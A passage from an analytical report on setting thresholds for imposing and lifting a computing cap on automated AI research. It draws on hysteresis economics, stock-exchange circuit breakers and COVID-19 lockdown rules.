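If the regulator could reduce the cost of lifting a restriction to zero, perhaps by writing the release procedure in advance, A + B would fall from 36 to 18 and h from 3 to 2.4. Both thresholds would move, so a regulator with a lower cost of lifting a restriction could also impose it sooner.

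### What makes the band lopsided

If x drifts, the band is no longer centred on zero. Suppose x rises by an average of 0.1 a month, which adds a term 0.1·D′(x) to the equation inside the band. With s = 1 and K = 18, the regulator should impose the restriction at 2.4 and lift it at −3.6. This band is hardly any wider than the one without drift, but its centre is 0.6 lower. A regulator who expects the danger to grow imposes the restriction earlier, because it will probably be needed anyway, and lifts it later.

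Discounting has a smaller effect, and it shifts the band only if the two costs differ. With a monthly discount rate r, the midpoint moves from zero to r(A − B)/2. At 1% a month, with costs of 30 and 6, it moves by 0.12. This shift is why the factory's two prices are centred on $105, since it pays $1,000 to open and nothing to close. Discounting also widens the band slightly, from 3 to 3.07 on each side in the standard case.

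Irreversible harm may shift the thresholds much further. Part of the shift comes from counting expected harm that the regulator left out of x. If unrestricted research has a 1% chance each month of causing a harm of 200, the restriction is worth 2 a month more than the regulator estimated. On the original x scale, both thresholds therefore move down by 2, from +3 and −3 to +1 and −5.

The other part is option value. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) introduced the idea separately. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. A planner can build the road later but can't bring the forest back. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will take the irreversible option too often, even if they aren't risk-averse.

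The argument also applies to lifting a restriction on research. Suppose lifting it this month gains 10 from faster research. Next month everyone will learn whether the research is safe, and there is a 50% chance that it is. If it is safe, unrestricted research gains another 20. If not, what developers did in the first month causes a loss of 30 that no later restriction can prevent.

- Lifting now is worth 10 + ½·20 − ½·30 = 5.
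- Waiting gives up the 10, but the regulator then lifts only if the research is safe, which is worth ½·20 = 10.

Waiting is worth twice as much as lifting the controls now. A regulator who looks only at averages would still lift them, because lifting has an average gain of 5 and keeping them has none. Lifting now would be right only if the first month's gain were above 15, but a regulator who ignored the prospect of learning would require only 5. Economists call the difference of 10 the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

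This argument depends on where the information comes from. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive over time whatever the planner decided. If the regulator in the example could learn only by lifting the restriction, waiting would be worth nothing, and lifting at 5 would be right. Automated research probably falls between these two cases. Auditors can study a model's behaviour while a computing cap is in force, but no one can observe how fast research goes with unlimited computing power unless someone has it. A small, closely watched exemption might supply some of that evidence at much less risk than lifting the cap.

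*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but it fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too. If a restriction would break up a research team for good, not imposing it has an option value, which pushes the thresholds back up.

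Work on firms that do research shows most clearly how far the thresholds can move. *"Reverse Hysteresis"* (Weeds, 1999) models a firm whose project has unpredictable outcomes and finds that the trigger for abandoning it can lie above the Marshallian exit point, so the firm sometimes drops its research while it still expects a profit. For a regulator, stopping the research means imposing the restriction, so the equivalent would be a trigger below zero, at which the restriction still does more harm that month than it prevents.

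### Where the assumptions fail for AI research

The formula assumes that the regulator observes x exactly, which no regulator will. Random error is the lesser problem. Suppose each monthly reading of x has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5, compared with 1 for the monthly movement in x itself. The regulator's best estimate should then move only about 18% of the way towards each new reading. Once the regulator has been doing this for a while, the estimate varies from month to month by exactly as much as x does, so the formula applies to the estimate and the thresholds are still ±3. The estimate is typically off by about 2, which makes the decisions worse, but widening the band would not improve them.

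Error that does not average out is more serious. Much of x is the expected cost of accidents that have never happened, and informed people disagree enormously about that cost. If one official thinks x is 10 and another thinks it is −10, the first would impose the restriction and the second would lift it, whether the band is 6 or 12 wide. Separate thresholds can stop a control from switching too often, but they can't determine whether it should be on.

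The second assumption is that nobody reacts to the rule. In AI research, two kinds of reaction are likely. First, the restriction lowers the reading, as the cap lowered the automation index from 55 to 35. The net benefit x depends on what the index would be without the cap, in this case 55, because the benefit of a cap is the difference it makes. The regulator has to estimate that number while the cap is on.

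Second, developers can read the rule and respond to it. With s = 1 and K = 18, a developer that reaches the trigger has an even chance of staying under the cap for more than six and a half years. This gives it a strong reason to stay below the trigger, which may be what the regulator wants, and an equally strong reason to hide that it has crossed. A wider band strengthens both incentives. Once developers start to manage their readings, x no longer wanders freely near the thresholds, and the formula is of little use there. The expectation of switching can also be costly in itself. Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) found that irreversible investment is especially sensitive to risk, and a developer may put off building a data centre because a cap might return. If so, K is larger than the cost of imposing and lifting the cap, and the band should be wider. Baldwin's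 *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* shows that the band tends to widen with such costs under a broad range of assumptions about how conditions change, including cases where firms have forward-looking expectations.

The third assumption is that x can fall as well as rise. If x could only rise, at a steady rate, the best rule would be to impose the restriction when x reached zero and never lift it. AI capability may never fall, but x could, because better safeguards reduce the benefit of a restriction even when the models are no weaker. If x tended to return to zero, the band would widen, because the benefit would partly fade before it had offset the cost. Under the more general formula of de Lataillade and colleagues, h rises from 3 to about 3.5 if x moves a tenth of the way back to zero each month.

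Sudden jumps are probably where a wandering x fits AI research least well, since a new model or a new safeguard can change the danger overnight. Suppose that x, besides its usual movement of 1 a month, jumps by 20 about once a year, as often down as up. Each jump takes x right across the band and wipes out any advantage either regulator had, which has the same effect on the calculation as discounting at a rate of one twelfth a month and gives an h of 3.7. A regulator who estimated s² from past records without separating out the jumps would get 34 instead of 1, and the formula would give an h of 9.8, more than two and a half times too wide.

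The jumps in x also make the exact release threshold less important. If x drops from 15 to −5 in a day because an independent test shows that a safeguard works, release thresholds of −3 and zero would both lift the restriction that day.

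## What do stock-market circuit breakers show about restarting?

Stock exchanges set rules in advance for when a trading restriction will end, and some of these rules have been used hundreds of times. The right rule for lifting a restriction depends on how much trading it stops. If an exchange limits only some trades, prices keep moving, so the exchange can wait for them to recover to a set level before lifting the limit. If it stops all trading, the index stays at its last value during the halt, so the exchange needs a different criterion for reopening.

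### A separate release level in New York

From 1990 to 2007, the New York Stock Exchange's Rule 80A had separate trigger and release levels for its limits on index arbitrage. In index arbitrage, traders profit from a gap between the price of a basket of stocks and the price of futures contracts on that basket by buying the cheaper and selling the other. A futures contract sets the price of a later trade in advance. Critics blamed index arbitrage for sharp market swings such as the crash of October 1987.

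The rule's wording appears in *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (1998), from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets. The limit began when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, moved 50 points from the previous day's close. After a fall, arbitrage traders could sell a stock only if its latest price change was upward. After a rise, a matching limit applied to buying. The exchange lifted the limit when the Dow returned to within 25 points of the previous close, and reimposed it if the Dow moved 50 points away again. Otherwise the limit ended with the trading day.

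When the rule took effect, the Dow stood at 2,905, so the trigger was a move of 1.7% and the band was just under 0.9%. Overdahl and McMillan (1997), in *Another Day, Another Collar*, counted 68 triggers on 67 days between August 1990 and December 1993, so the limit came on twice in the same day only once.

By November 1998 the Dow had reached 8,915, so the 50-point trigger was a move of 0.56%, and the gap between the trigger and release levels had shrunk to 0.28%. The limit came on 29 times in 1995, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NYSE Looks to Loosen Dow Trading ‘Collar’*, and 366 times in 1998. A year has about 250 trading days, so at least 110 of the 1998 activations were repeats within a day. The limit kept switching on and off, even though the release level was still half the trigger, because the exchange had fixed both in points while the market's ordinary daily movement in points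 kept growing.

In February 1999 the exchange switched to percentages, imposing the limit at 2% and lifting it at about 1%. It recalculated the levels every quarter from the index's average in the previous month, rounding down to the nearest ten points. With an average of 8,915, for example, 2% is 178 points, so the limit would begin at 170. Half of that is 85, so the limit would end at 80. A 2% trigger would have operated 42 times in 1998 instead of 366, according to the SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Rule Change by the New York Stock Exchange* (1999). Because the exchange raised the trigger and widened the band together, we can't tell from these figures how much of the drop came from the wider band.

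The new limit was triggered only once in 2004 and 2005 combined, and 15 times in 2007 before the exchange abolished it that October. The SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2007) gives the exchange's reasons. The exchange had concluded that the limit neither restrained nor increased volatility, and that markets were as likely to reverse direction without it. The limit also singled out one trading strategy when many others had appeared. None of these reasons concerned the release level.

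Studies of the rule mostly support the exchange. Overdahl and McMillan compared 39 midday triggers with 27 similar market moves, nearly all from the years before the rule. Index arbitrage fell to less than a third of its expected volume and gaps between stock and futures prices closed more slowly, but the two markets stayed linked and trading costs did not change. Ergun (2009), in *NYSE Rule 80A restrictions on index arbitrage and market linkage*, also found that the rule failed to separate the two markets. Goldstein (2015), in *Circuit Breakers, Trading Collars, and Volatility Transmission Across Markets*, found a small but statistically significant fall in volatility, but the effect was smaller in falling markets than in rising ones, so it would be little help in a crash.

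Rule 80A's limit was probably easier to lift because it was weak. It hardly affected the Dow, so a recovery in the index reflected the market rather than the limit, and lifting the limit was unlikely to send the index back to the trigger. A computing cap that slowed automated research would lower the measurement that triggered it, so a release level at half the trigger could lead to a cycle of lifting and reimposing the cap, which Rule 80A avoided.

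### Market-wide halts that end by the clock

US exchanges adopted market-wide halts, or circuit breakers, in 1988. The original rule stopped trading for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points (then about 12%) and for two hours if it fell 400 (about 19%). As with Rule 80A, these thresholds shrank in percentage terms as the market rose. The exchanges had raised them to 350 and 550 points by the first use, on 27 October 1997, but a 350-point fall was then only 4.54%.

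Trading stopped at 2:36 p.m. that day and resumed at 3:06. Prices fell quickly, and 24 minutes later the Dow reached the second level, which closed the market half an hour early. The SEC staff report *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998) concluded that the first level was too low. Trading had been orderly, and most firms waited out the halt.

The current rule dates from 2012 and uses the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. A fall of 7% or 13% from the previous close stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 7% and 13% halts apply only before 3:25 p.m., and each can happen only once a day.

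The once-a-day limit serves the same purpose as a separate release threshold. A market that reopens 7% down is still at the trigger, so a rule based only on the size of the decline would halt it again immediately. Under the actual rule, the next halt comes at 13%. The exchanges avoid repeated halts at 7%, but accept that the total decline may nearly double before trading stops again.

After the 15-minute halt, each stock's main exchange holds a reopening auction, which collects buy and sell orders and matches them at a single price. In practice, other exchanges wait for that auction before they trade the stock. A separate scheme, Limit Up/Limit Down, sets a moving price band for each stock and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band. These single-stock pauses also end with an auction.

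The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic reached the United States. Representatives of the exchanges and advisers from trading and investment firms wrote the official review, *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

| Date | Halt began | Day's lowest point | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
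| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The market fell further after every halt, but the day's decline never reached 13%. All S&P 500 stocks reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The working group also found that second-to-second movement in quoted prices soon subsided after the auctions, to about the level of other days in that turbulent spring. The group concluded that the halts appeared to calm the market "without causing harm".

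The evidence that the halts calmed the market is weaker than the evidence that the halt mechanism worked. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, when prices are often jumpy and then settle anyway, and the group had no comparison days with equally large falls but no halt. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, which tries to separate the effect of the halts from other changes, found that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices increased immediately after reopening. It also found more trading and more buying of the stocks that had fallen hardest, and its conclusion on balance was in favour of the halts.

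Some exchanges limited the reopening price and kept an auction open longer if the orders would have matched outside those limits, but Nasdaq, at that time, did not. Exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares) and similar products were more likely to hit a single-stock pause soon after reopening if their auction lacked this extension. The exchanges also changed the order of reopening. Since October 2020, S&P 500 futures have resumed trading after 10 minutes, five minutes before stocks, so stock traders can see a fresh price before their own market opens.

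### Four days in China

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of January 2016. A fall of 5% stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7% closed the market for the rest of the day. The breaker was triggered on two of its first four trading days, 4 and 7 January, and the authorities then abolished it, according to MIT Sloan. On both days the fall reached 7% within minutes of the market reopening.

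| Rule | First halt | Second level | Distance | After the first halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, October 1997 | 4.5% | 7.1% | 2.6 points | Second level reached in 24 minutes |
| China, January 2016 | 5% | 7% | 2 points | Second level reached on both days |
| US, March 2020 | 7% | 13% | 6 points | Second level not reached on any of four days |

The short distance between China's levels could have caused the second halts even if traders took no notice of the rule. Suppose the market reopens at about the level where it stopped, and from there the index wanders up and down at random, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points over the rest of the day. The chance that it touches a level d points lower at some time before the close is

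P = 2Φ(−d/3)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For China's 2 points this gives 50%, and for the 6 points of the present US rule it gives 5%. The halt doesn't enter the formula at all, so a pause helps only if it brings in buyers or new information that changes where prices go next.

China's trading halts seem to have delayed the adjustment of prices to new information without stabilising the market (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*).

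UA.News' *Trading halted in South Korea after KOSPI fell more than 8%* (2026) lists the country's circuit-breaker levels as falls of 8%, 15% and 20% in its main index, the KOSPI. The index must stay at or below the first level for one minute to trigger a halt, which lasts 20 minutes and is followed by a 10-minute auction. On 15 October 2026 the rule stopped trading shortly after noon, and the KOSPI ended the day down 7.57%.

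The same rule halted trading again three minutes after the market opened on 6 November, for the tenth time that year according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). US exchanges used their market-wide halts on only five days between 1988 and 2021. A threshold set as a percentage keeps pace with a growing index, but it doesn't adjust when the market becomes more volatile.

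Korea also has a milder control, the "sidecar". When futures fell more than 5% for at least a minute on 2 February, the exchange suspended computer-driven sell orders for five minutes (Han 2026, *Sell-side sidecar activated on Kospi after index futures post steep fall*). New York also had a five-minute sidecar, but dropped it in 1999. The exchange had found that traders entered few such orders while it was in force, and SEC staff saw no effect on the market's fall in October 1997.

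### Do traders hurry as a threshold nears?

A circuit breaker may make a halt more likely, because traders who expect one may rush to sell before it begins and push the price to the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, show how the prospect of a halt can lower prices even when investors fully understand the rule. In their model, some investors are more optimistic about a stock than others, and the optimists borrow from the pessimists to hold more of it. They can manage this debt while they are able to sell at any moment. During a halt they can't sell, and a large fall in the stock's value could leave them unable to repay, so they have to reduce their borrowing by the time trading stops. To do this they sell stock to the pessimists, who will hold more of it only at a lower price.

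The expectation of that lower price affects trading well before the halt. Suppose a stock would trade at 96 if no halt were possible and at 90 at the moment of a halt. If the chance of a halt is q, the price is roughly 96 − 6q. Then bad news arrives that would normally lower the price by 1, and it also raises q from 10% to 50%. The higher chance of a halt takes off another 2.4, so the price falls by 3.4. (These numbers are invented, and the published model is more complicated.) As the price nears the threshold, each piece of news moves it more, which makes it more likely to reach the threshold.

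In the full model, volatility and trading activity rise sharply near the threshold, and large falls become more likely than large rises. Chen and colleagues report that market data support these predictions. An earlier draft, by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), found that a breaker also tends to lower the stock price. They conclude that a breaker harms investors when they trade to share risk, but can help when they speculate on mistaken beliefs.

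*Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares some market falls, in which people sell because they fear that others will sell first, to bank runs. A halt can interrupt such a run, but a halt that people see coming might also start one.

The events of 1997 give some support to both sides. At 1:59 p.m. the Dow came within seven points of the first trigger and then recovered about 70 points, which is hard to explain if the threshold was pulling it down. Trading volume also did not surge before the first halt. But S&P 500 stocks fell at 0.10% a minute before the second halt, compared with 0.03% before the first. Nearly all the firms that the SEC staff interviewed said the second trigger had a strong magnet effect. The staff thought it might have had some, but would not draw a firm conclusion from a single event.

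The working group found no magnet effect at 7% or 13% in March 2020, meaning that traders did not rush to trade before a halt. One of its arguments was that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March and turned back before reaching 7%. Its other argument, that the index kept falling after the 7% halts, is weaker, because a fall after a halt is little evidence of whether traders rushed before it. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, reported that traders tended to avoid aggressive trading just before the halts. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy instead saw price falls that seemed to accelerate towards the threshold.

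Accelerating falls are weak evidence of a magnet effect, because a market whose fall is speeding up for any reason is more likely to reach the threshold. A stronger test would compare equally large falls with and without a breaker in force, but large falls are rare. The working group counted only 16 times since 1962 that the S&P 500 had fallen 7% within a day.

The length of the halt might explain some of the disagreement. A 15-minute pause does little harm to most traders, but in 1997 reaching the second level could shut them out until the next morning. The working group declined to say whether a magnet exists near 20%, the only US level that now closes the market for the day, because the market has never fallen close enough to that level to provide data.

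### What carries over to AI research

A developer close to a trigger would have a similar reason to hurry. If its automation index is at 48 and automated research must halt at 50, it may start its largest experiments at once to get the results before the halt. If this magnet effect does grow with the length of the halt, a restriction of several months should produce a stronger one than any seen on a stock exchange. A trigger that requires a speed-up to last for months, as OpenAI's does, also gives the developer months to hurry.

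Limits that tighten gradually should reduce the rush before a halt. On the ladder described earlier, a computing cap applies from a speed-up of 3, so a developer approaching the halt at 5 has less computing power to rush with. Developers could also rush before the cap begins, but they would have less reason to, because they lose less from a cap than from a halt.

The distance between rungs also matters after a restart. A developer that waits out a fixed period under a cap restarts with models at least as capable as when it stopped, so it may be close to the next rung, as the Chinese market was when it reopened 5% down. A regulator that lifts controls after a fixed period should expect the developer to reach the next rung soon, unless the rungs are far apart or something changed during the wait.

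US exchanges also take part in tests of their halts and reopenings four times a year. While preparing a test in 2019, they found they had different plans for opening on the morning after a 20% fall, and they agreed on a common procedure the following March. An AI regulator could similarly rehearse who checks a developer's safeguards, who gives permission and which work restarts first. It could also allow a small set of monitored experiments before lifting a cap on everything else, much as futures are allowed to trade five minutes early.

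The fixed waiting time is harder to copy. Fifteen minutes can be enough for a stock market because traders send in orders during the halt, and the auction turns those orders into the new price that the market needs to restart. A halt on research, like Amodei's waiting period, produces the information needed to restart only if someone tests the model in the meantime. Mistakes also do less harm to an exchange. If it reopens too early, it can stop trading again the same day, and reopening ten minutes late matters little, whereas a halt on research would last months.

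A halt also has to cover the places where the activity could move. SEC staff thought the prospect of an early close in 1997 may have shifted selling to the futures market, where orders went through faster. During the March 2020 halts, the futures exchange manually halted trading about a minute after the stock exchanges did, and traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts in those gaps. Automated research could move to a developer or country outside the restriction, and it would have months to do so.

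Finally, a regulator should be careful about copying the quarterly reset of thresholds that fixed Rule 80A. The reset works in a stock market because investors care how far prices have fallen from their recent level. But automated research is no less dangerous because last quarter's models were nearly as capable. If a regulator reset its threshold each quarter to match the newest models, the threshold would rise along with the danger and might never be reached.

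## What do epidemic and security alert levels show about stepping down?

Epidemic restrictions last for weeks or months, so they resemble a long restriction on AI research more closely than a trading halt does. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many governments published the levels at which they would tighten and relax their rules, and modellers simulated the results. The simulations suggest that the release threshold has little effect on how much of the time restrictions are in force, and that the measures kept in place after release matter far more. Terrorism alerts have a different problem, because an official who lowers one may be blamed if an attack follows.

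### Two thresholds for a lockdown

The best-known simulation of a lockdown with separate thresholds is in the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team's *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (2020), usually called Report 9. The team modelled Great Britain over two years. In the case they illustrated, social distancing and school closures began when new COVID-19 cases in intensive care exceeded 100 a week, and ended when they fell below 50 a week. Home isolation of patients and quarantine of their households continued throughout. The distancing and closures were in force about two thirds of the time.

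The team also tested triggers from 60 to 400 cases a week and release thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75% of the trigger. The table shows the results with all four measures in place, for a virus that each infected person would pass to an average of 2.4 others if nobody took precautions.

| Trigger (weekly cases) | Deaths, release at 25% of trigger | Deaths, release at 50% | Deaths, release at 75% | Time under restrictions (release at 25%) |
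|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8,700 | 10,000 | 11,000 | 78% |
| 100 | 13,000 | 15,000 | 16,000 | 77% |
| 200 | 24,000 | 27,000 | 30,000 | 74% |
| 300 | 34,000 | 37,000 | 39,000 | 74% |
| 400 | 39,000 | 46,000 | 51,000 | 71% |

With no measures, the model projected 510,000 deaths. Raising the trigger from 60 to 400 more than quadrupled deaths and cut the share of time under restrictions by only seven percentage points. The release threshold had a smaller effect on deaths. According to the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team, it did not affect peak demand for beds or the share of time under restrictions, although a lower threshold made each period of restriction longer.

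### Why the share of time stays the same

The mathematician Timothy Gowers, in *How long should a lockdown-relaxation cycle last?*, gave a simple model that explains this. Suppose infections grow at a steady rate λ while the rules are relaxed and shrink at a steady rate μ during lockdown. The government imposes the lockdown at T and lifts it at S. Then

time relaxed = ln(T/S) / λ

time in lockdown = ln(T/S) / μ

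The two thresholds appear only in the logarithm, which cancels when we work out the share of time in lockdown:

share = λ / (λ + μ)

For example, suppose cases double every week when people are free to mix and halve every two weeks in lockdown. If lockdown starts at 100 cases and ends at 50, each cycle has one week of free mixing and two weeks of lockdown. If it ends at 25 instead, each cycle has two weeks of free mixing and four of lockdown. The country spends two thirds of its time in lockdown either way, but switches half as often with the lower threshold for lifting.

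The thresholds do affect the number of infections. Over a full cycle the average level is

(T − S) / ln(T/S)

With a trigger of 100, this gives average infections of 87 for a release threshold of 75, 72 for 50 and 54 for 25. Releasing at 25 instead of 75 cuts average infections by 38%, but in Report 9 the same change cut deaths by only 19%. Delay probably explains part of the difference. The Imperial team estimated that restrictions take two to three weeks to show up in hospital numbers, and cases keep rising past the trigger in the meantime, whatever the release threshold.

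Halving both thresholds halves the infections and adds no time in lockdown, so Gowers concluded that both should be as low as possible. He took this as an argument for getting cases so low that testing and contact tracing could replace lockdowns. He also found that, for a given release threshold, the trigger should be close to it, which makes the cycles short. But if hospital capacity fixes the trigger instead, a lower release threshold means fewer infections and longer cycles. Gowers's model also leaves out the cost of switching, which is the main reason for a wide gap between the thresholds in Dixit's analysis of firms.

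A computing cap could follow the same pattern if it steadily lowered an automation index and the index rose steadily again once the cap was lifted. A wider band would then reduce the number of switches but not the share of time a developer spent under the cap.

### Measurements or a calendar

Some modellers wanted to replace measured thresholds with fixed schedules. Scientific American's *The New Science of Lockdowns* argues for short, regular lockdowns, because a policy that reacts to each new reading also reacts to measurement errors. Medical Xpress' *Rolling 50/30 day cycle of lockdown and relaxation could help manage COVID-19* (2020) reported a modelling study of 16 countries that favoured a longer cycle of 50 days of restrictions followed by 30 of relaxation.

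Report 9 came to the opposite conclusion, that triggers based on hospital data are more robust to uncertainty than fixed durations are. The two conclusions concern different kinds of uncertainty. Restrictions with a fixed duration aren't affected by faulty data, but they also don't adjust if the virus spreads faster than expected. Eleven days before Report 9, Imperial College London's *Timing and local triggering of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality* (2020) had simulated restrictions lasting a fixed two or three months, but it stated that in reality the main criterion for stopping would be a sustained drop in cases.

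### Austin's hospital admissions

Austin, Texas, used a staged system that researchers designed by simulation. The first version, described in *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges* (Duque, Morton and colleagues, 2020), had only two states, lockdown and relaxed. Lockdown began when the seven-day average of daily COVID-19 admissions rose above a trigger, which was 80 until the end of September 2020 and 215 after that. It ended only when admissions fell below the same trigger and COVID-19 patients occupied less than 60% of the city's surge capacity of about 3,240 beds.

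The second condition for release uses the number of occupied beds, which measures how much room hospitals have left and plays no part in the trigger. Admissions measure only how fast patients are arriving. Duque and colleagues added the condition to guard against relaxing while hospitals were still fairly full. In their simulations, the policy needed 135 days of lockdown on average, compared with 555 for a lockdown that lasted until September 2021. It also led to more than 30 times as many deaths as the longer lockdown, because they designed it to protect hospitals rather than to minimise infections.

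Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021), in *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*, extended this to four stages (blue, yellow, orange and red). Yellow began at 10 daily admissions, orange at 20 and red at 120. The city would step down when admissions fell below the same numbers, but it had to spend at least two weeks in each stage. To set the thresholds, the researchers assumed that each stage cost ten times as much per day as the one below it, and looked for the set with the lowest total cost that kept intensive care within its 331 beds in at least 95% of simulations. They tested the result on 300 new simulations of the year from October 2020.

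| Rule | Red stage begins at | Median days in red | Chance of exceeding intensive-care capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four stages, optimised | 120 admissions a day | 14 | 2.7% |
| Two stages, optimised | 90 admissions a day | 65 | 1.7% |
| Based on France's rule | 60% of intensive-care beds | 39 | 38% |
| Harvard Global Health Institute | 25 new cases a day per 100,000 people | 42 | 0% |

The French thresholds did worse than Austin's on both counts. Intensive-care occupancy rises later than admissions, so the red stage started too late. Occupancy also falls later, which would tend to delay release. The tested version left out a condition in France's actual rule, which also required a high infection rate for the top level. Including it would have made the red stage start even later, so the omission doesn't explain the poor result. But Yang and colleagues tested all the rules in the model they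 had used to choose their own thresholds, which favours those thresholds.

The median time in red, the strictest stage, was 14 days, which is also the minimum stay. Yang and colleagues note that when admissions briefly passed 120, the city often returned to orange as soon as the two weeks were over. In those runs the minimum stay, not the release threshold, determined when red ended.

In October 2020 Austin's hospitals cut their estimate of intensive-care capacity for COVID-19 from 331 beds to 200, and the researchers lowered the orange and red thresholds to match. In the real winter wave, the city moved to red on 23 December, to orange on 9 February and to yellow on 13 March. Red lasted 48 days, more than three times the simulated median. Intensive-care use peaked just below 200 beds on 12 January, so the city stayed in red for four weeks after the peak.

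### What people return to after release

The widest range of outcomes for a single pair of thresholds comes from simulations of Mendoza, a province of Argentina. In *A modelling study highlights the power of detecting and isolating asymptomatic*, Mayorga, García Samartino and colleagues (2020) simulated lockdowns that began when COVID-19 patients filled 50% of the intensive-care beds set aside for them and ended when they filled 30%. They kept both thresholds fixed and varied what happened between lockdowns.

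In the model, if people went back to normal life and each infected person infected four others, hospitals collapsed in every part of the province. If distancing and some closures continued, so that each infected person infected two others, two lockdowns kept the urban north from running out of beds, but the more rural areas still ran out. Sharing all the beds across the province kept the system within capacity but required 4.5 months of lockdown. When 45% of infected people without symptoms were also detected and isolated, the province needed no lockdown.

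The study reports results only for the 50% and 30% thresholds, so it can't show whether they were good choices. In its results, the same thresholds can lead to a collapse or to no lockdown, depending on which lesser measures remain. A regulator planning to lift a computing cap should therefore choose which audits and safeguards to keep as carefully as it chooses the release threshold.

Researchers have more often varied the trigger than the release threshold. Runge, Richardson and colleagues, in *Modeling robust COVID-19 intensive care unit occupancy thresholds for imposing mitigation*, tested eleven intensive-care triggers for Chicago. To keep intensive care within capacity, restrictions had to start at 60% occupancy or below when infections rose moderately, and at 40% or below when they rose faster. Waiting seven days after the trigger raised the chance of running out of beds by 10–60%,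 and stronger restrictions could not make up for the delay. When danger grows quickly, this is a reason to require that conditions persist before lifting controls, but not before imposing them. Restrictions in the Chicago model never end, so it offers no guidance on when to lift them.

*Adaptive COVID-19 Mitigation Strategies* (Sanstead, Li and colleagues, 2023) simulated restrictions in Minnesota with no set level for lifting them. Instead, they ended 14 days after the number of people in hospital peaked. The wait gave officials time to recognise the peak and made it more likely that conditions in hospitals would keep improving. Restrictions lasted 32 days on average and were in force 23% of the time. Raising the trigger from 8 to 10 weekly admissions per 100,000 people led to higher peaks and barely reduced the time under restrictions, much as in Report 9. Giving people two weeks instead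 of one to adjust to each change made the restrictions last longer.

### Rules that made stepping down slower

Germany's "federal emergency brake" of April 2021 set a longer waiting time for lifting restrictions than for imposing them. It applied to each district separately and included limits on private gatherings. According to the text reprinted in a Bundestag paper, the restrictions applied once a district's seven-day count of new infections had exceeded 100 per 100,000 residents on three consecutive days. The draft law from the Bundesgesundheitsministerium, the federal health ministry, lifted them after five consecutive working days below 100, and parliament kept that condition. Either change took effect two days after its condition was met.

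In practice the difference was small. If the figure was above 100 on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, restrictions began on Friday, four days after the first high reading. If it was below 100 from Monday to Friday, they ended on Sunday, six days after the first low one. German law counts Saturday but not Sunday as a working day, so if a run of low readings began on a Thursday, restrictions ended seven days later.

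The readings also overlapped, because each was a total for the past seven days. The first and third shared five days, so one large outbreak could keep the figure above 100 for all three. The first and fifth still shared three days. As with a noisy automation index, several readings in a row provide less protection when they share the same errors.

The brake's trigger and release thresholds were the same, but at least one state added a lower level. In Saxony-Anhalt, residents got some freedoms back at 100, but Salzlandkreis' *Dreizehnte Verordnung über Maßnahmen zur Eindämmung der Ausbreitung des neuartigen Coronavirus* allowed further reopening only after five days below 50, generally for people with a negative test.

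The brake took effect on 23 April 2021 and expired on 30 June, according to the Bundestag's research service. Infections fell across Germany for most of those ten weeks, so the period gives little evidence on whether the rule prevented controls from being repeatedly imposed and lifted.

California made stepping down much slower than stepping up. From the end of August 2020, its Blueprint for a Safer Economy placed each county in one of four tiers based on its new cases and share of positive tests. A county in the strictest tier, purple, had more than 7 new cases a day per 100,000 people. To move down, a county had to spend at least three weeks in its tier and meet the next tier's criteria for two weeks in a row, and it could move only one tier at a time. Getting from purple to the mildest tier, yellow, therefore took at least nine weeks.

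At first, a California county moved to a stricter tier only after two consecutive weeks of worse readings. On 16 November 2020, as cases surged, the state cut this to one week and let counties move up several tiers at once. A single announcement raised the number of counties in purple, the strictest tier, from 13 to 41 out of 58. Even then, a county could complete at most one cycle of tightening and relaxing every four weeks.

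California later raised a release threshold for a good reason. In March 2021, after health workers had given two million vaccine doses in the state's most disadvantaged areas, it let counties leave the purple tier at 10 daily cases per 100,000 instead of 7. The same number of infections now led to fewer deaths, so a higher threshold was acceptable. The change depended on vaccinations people had already received, unlike a reset that raises the threshold whenever the latest readings rise.

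Counts of how often individual places switched seem to be scarce. As a rough national example, the United Kingdom was in its third lockdown when Christina Pagel (2021) wrote in *Covid-19*, ten months after the first began. The dwell times in California's rules limited how often counties could switch, but they don't show how often counties did.

### A terrorism alert that stayed up

The United States introduced a colour-coded terrorism scale in March 2002. It had five levels, from green (low) through blue, yellow and orange to red (severe), and began at yellow. The presidential directive that created it required officials to review the level at regular intervals but gave no condition for lowering it.

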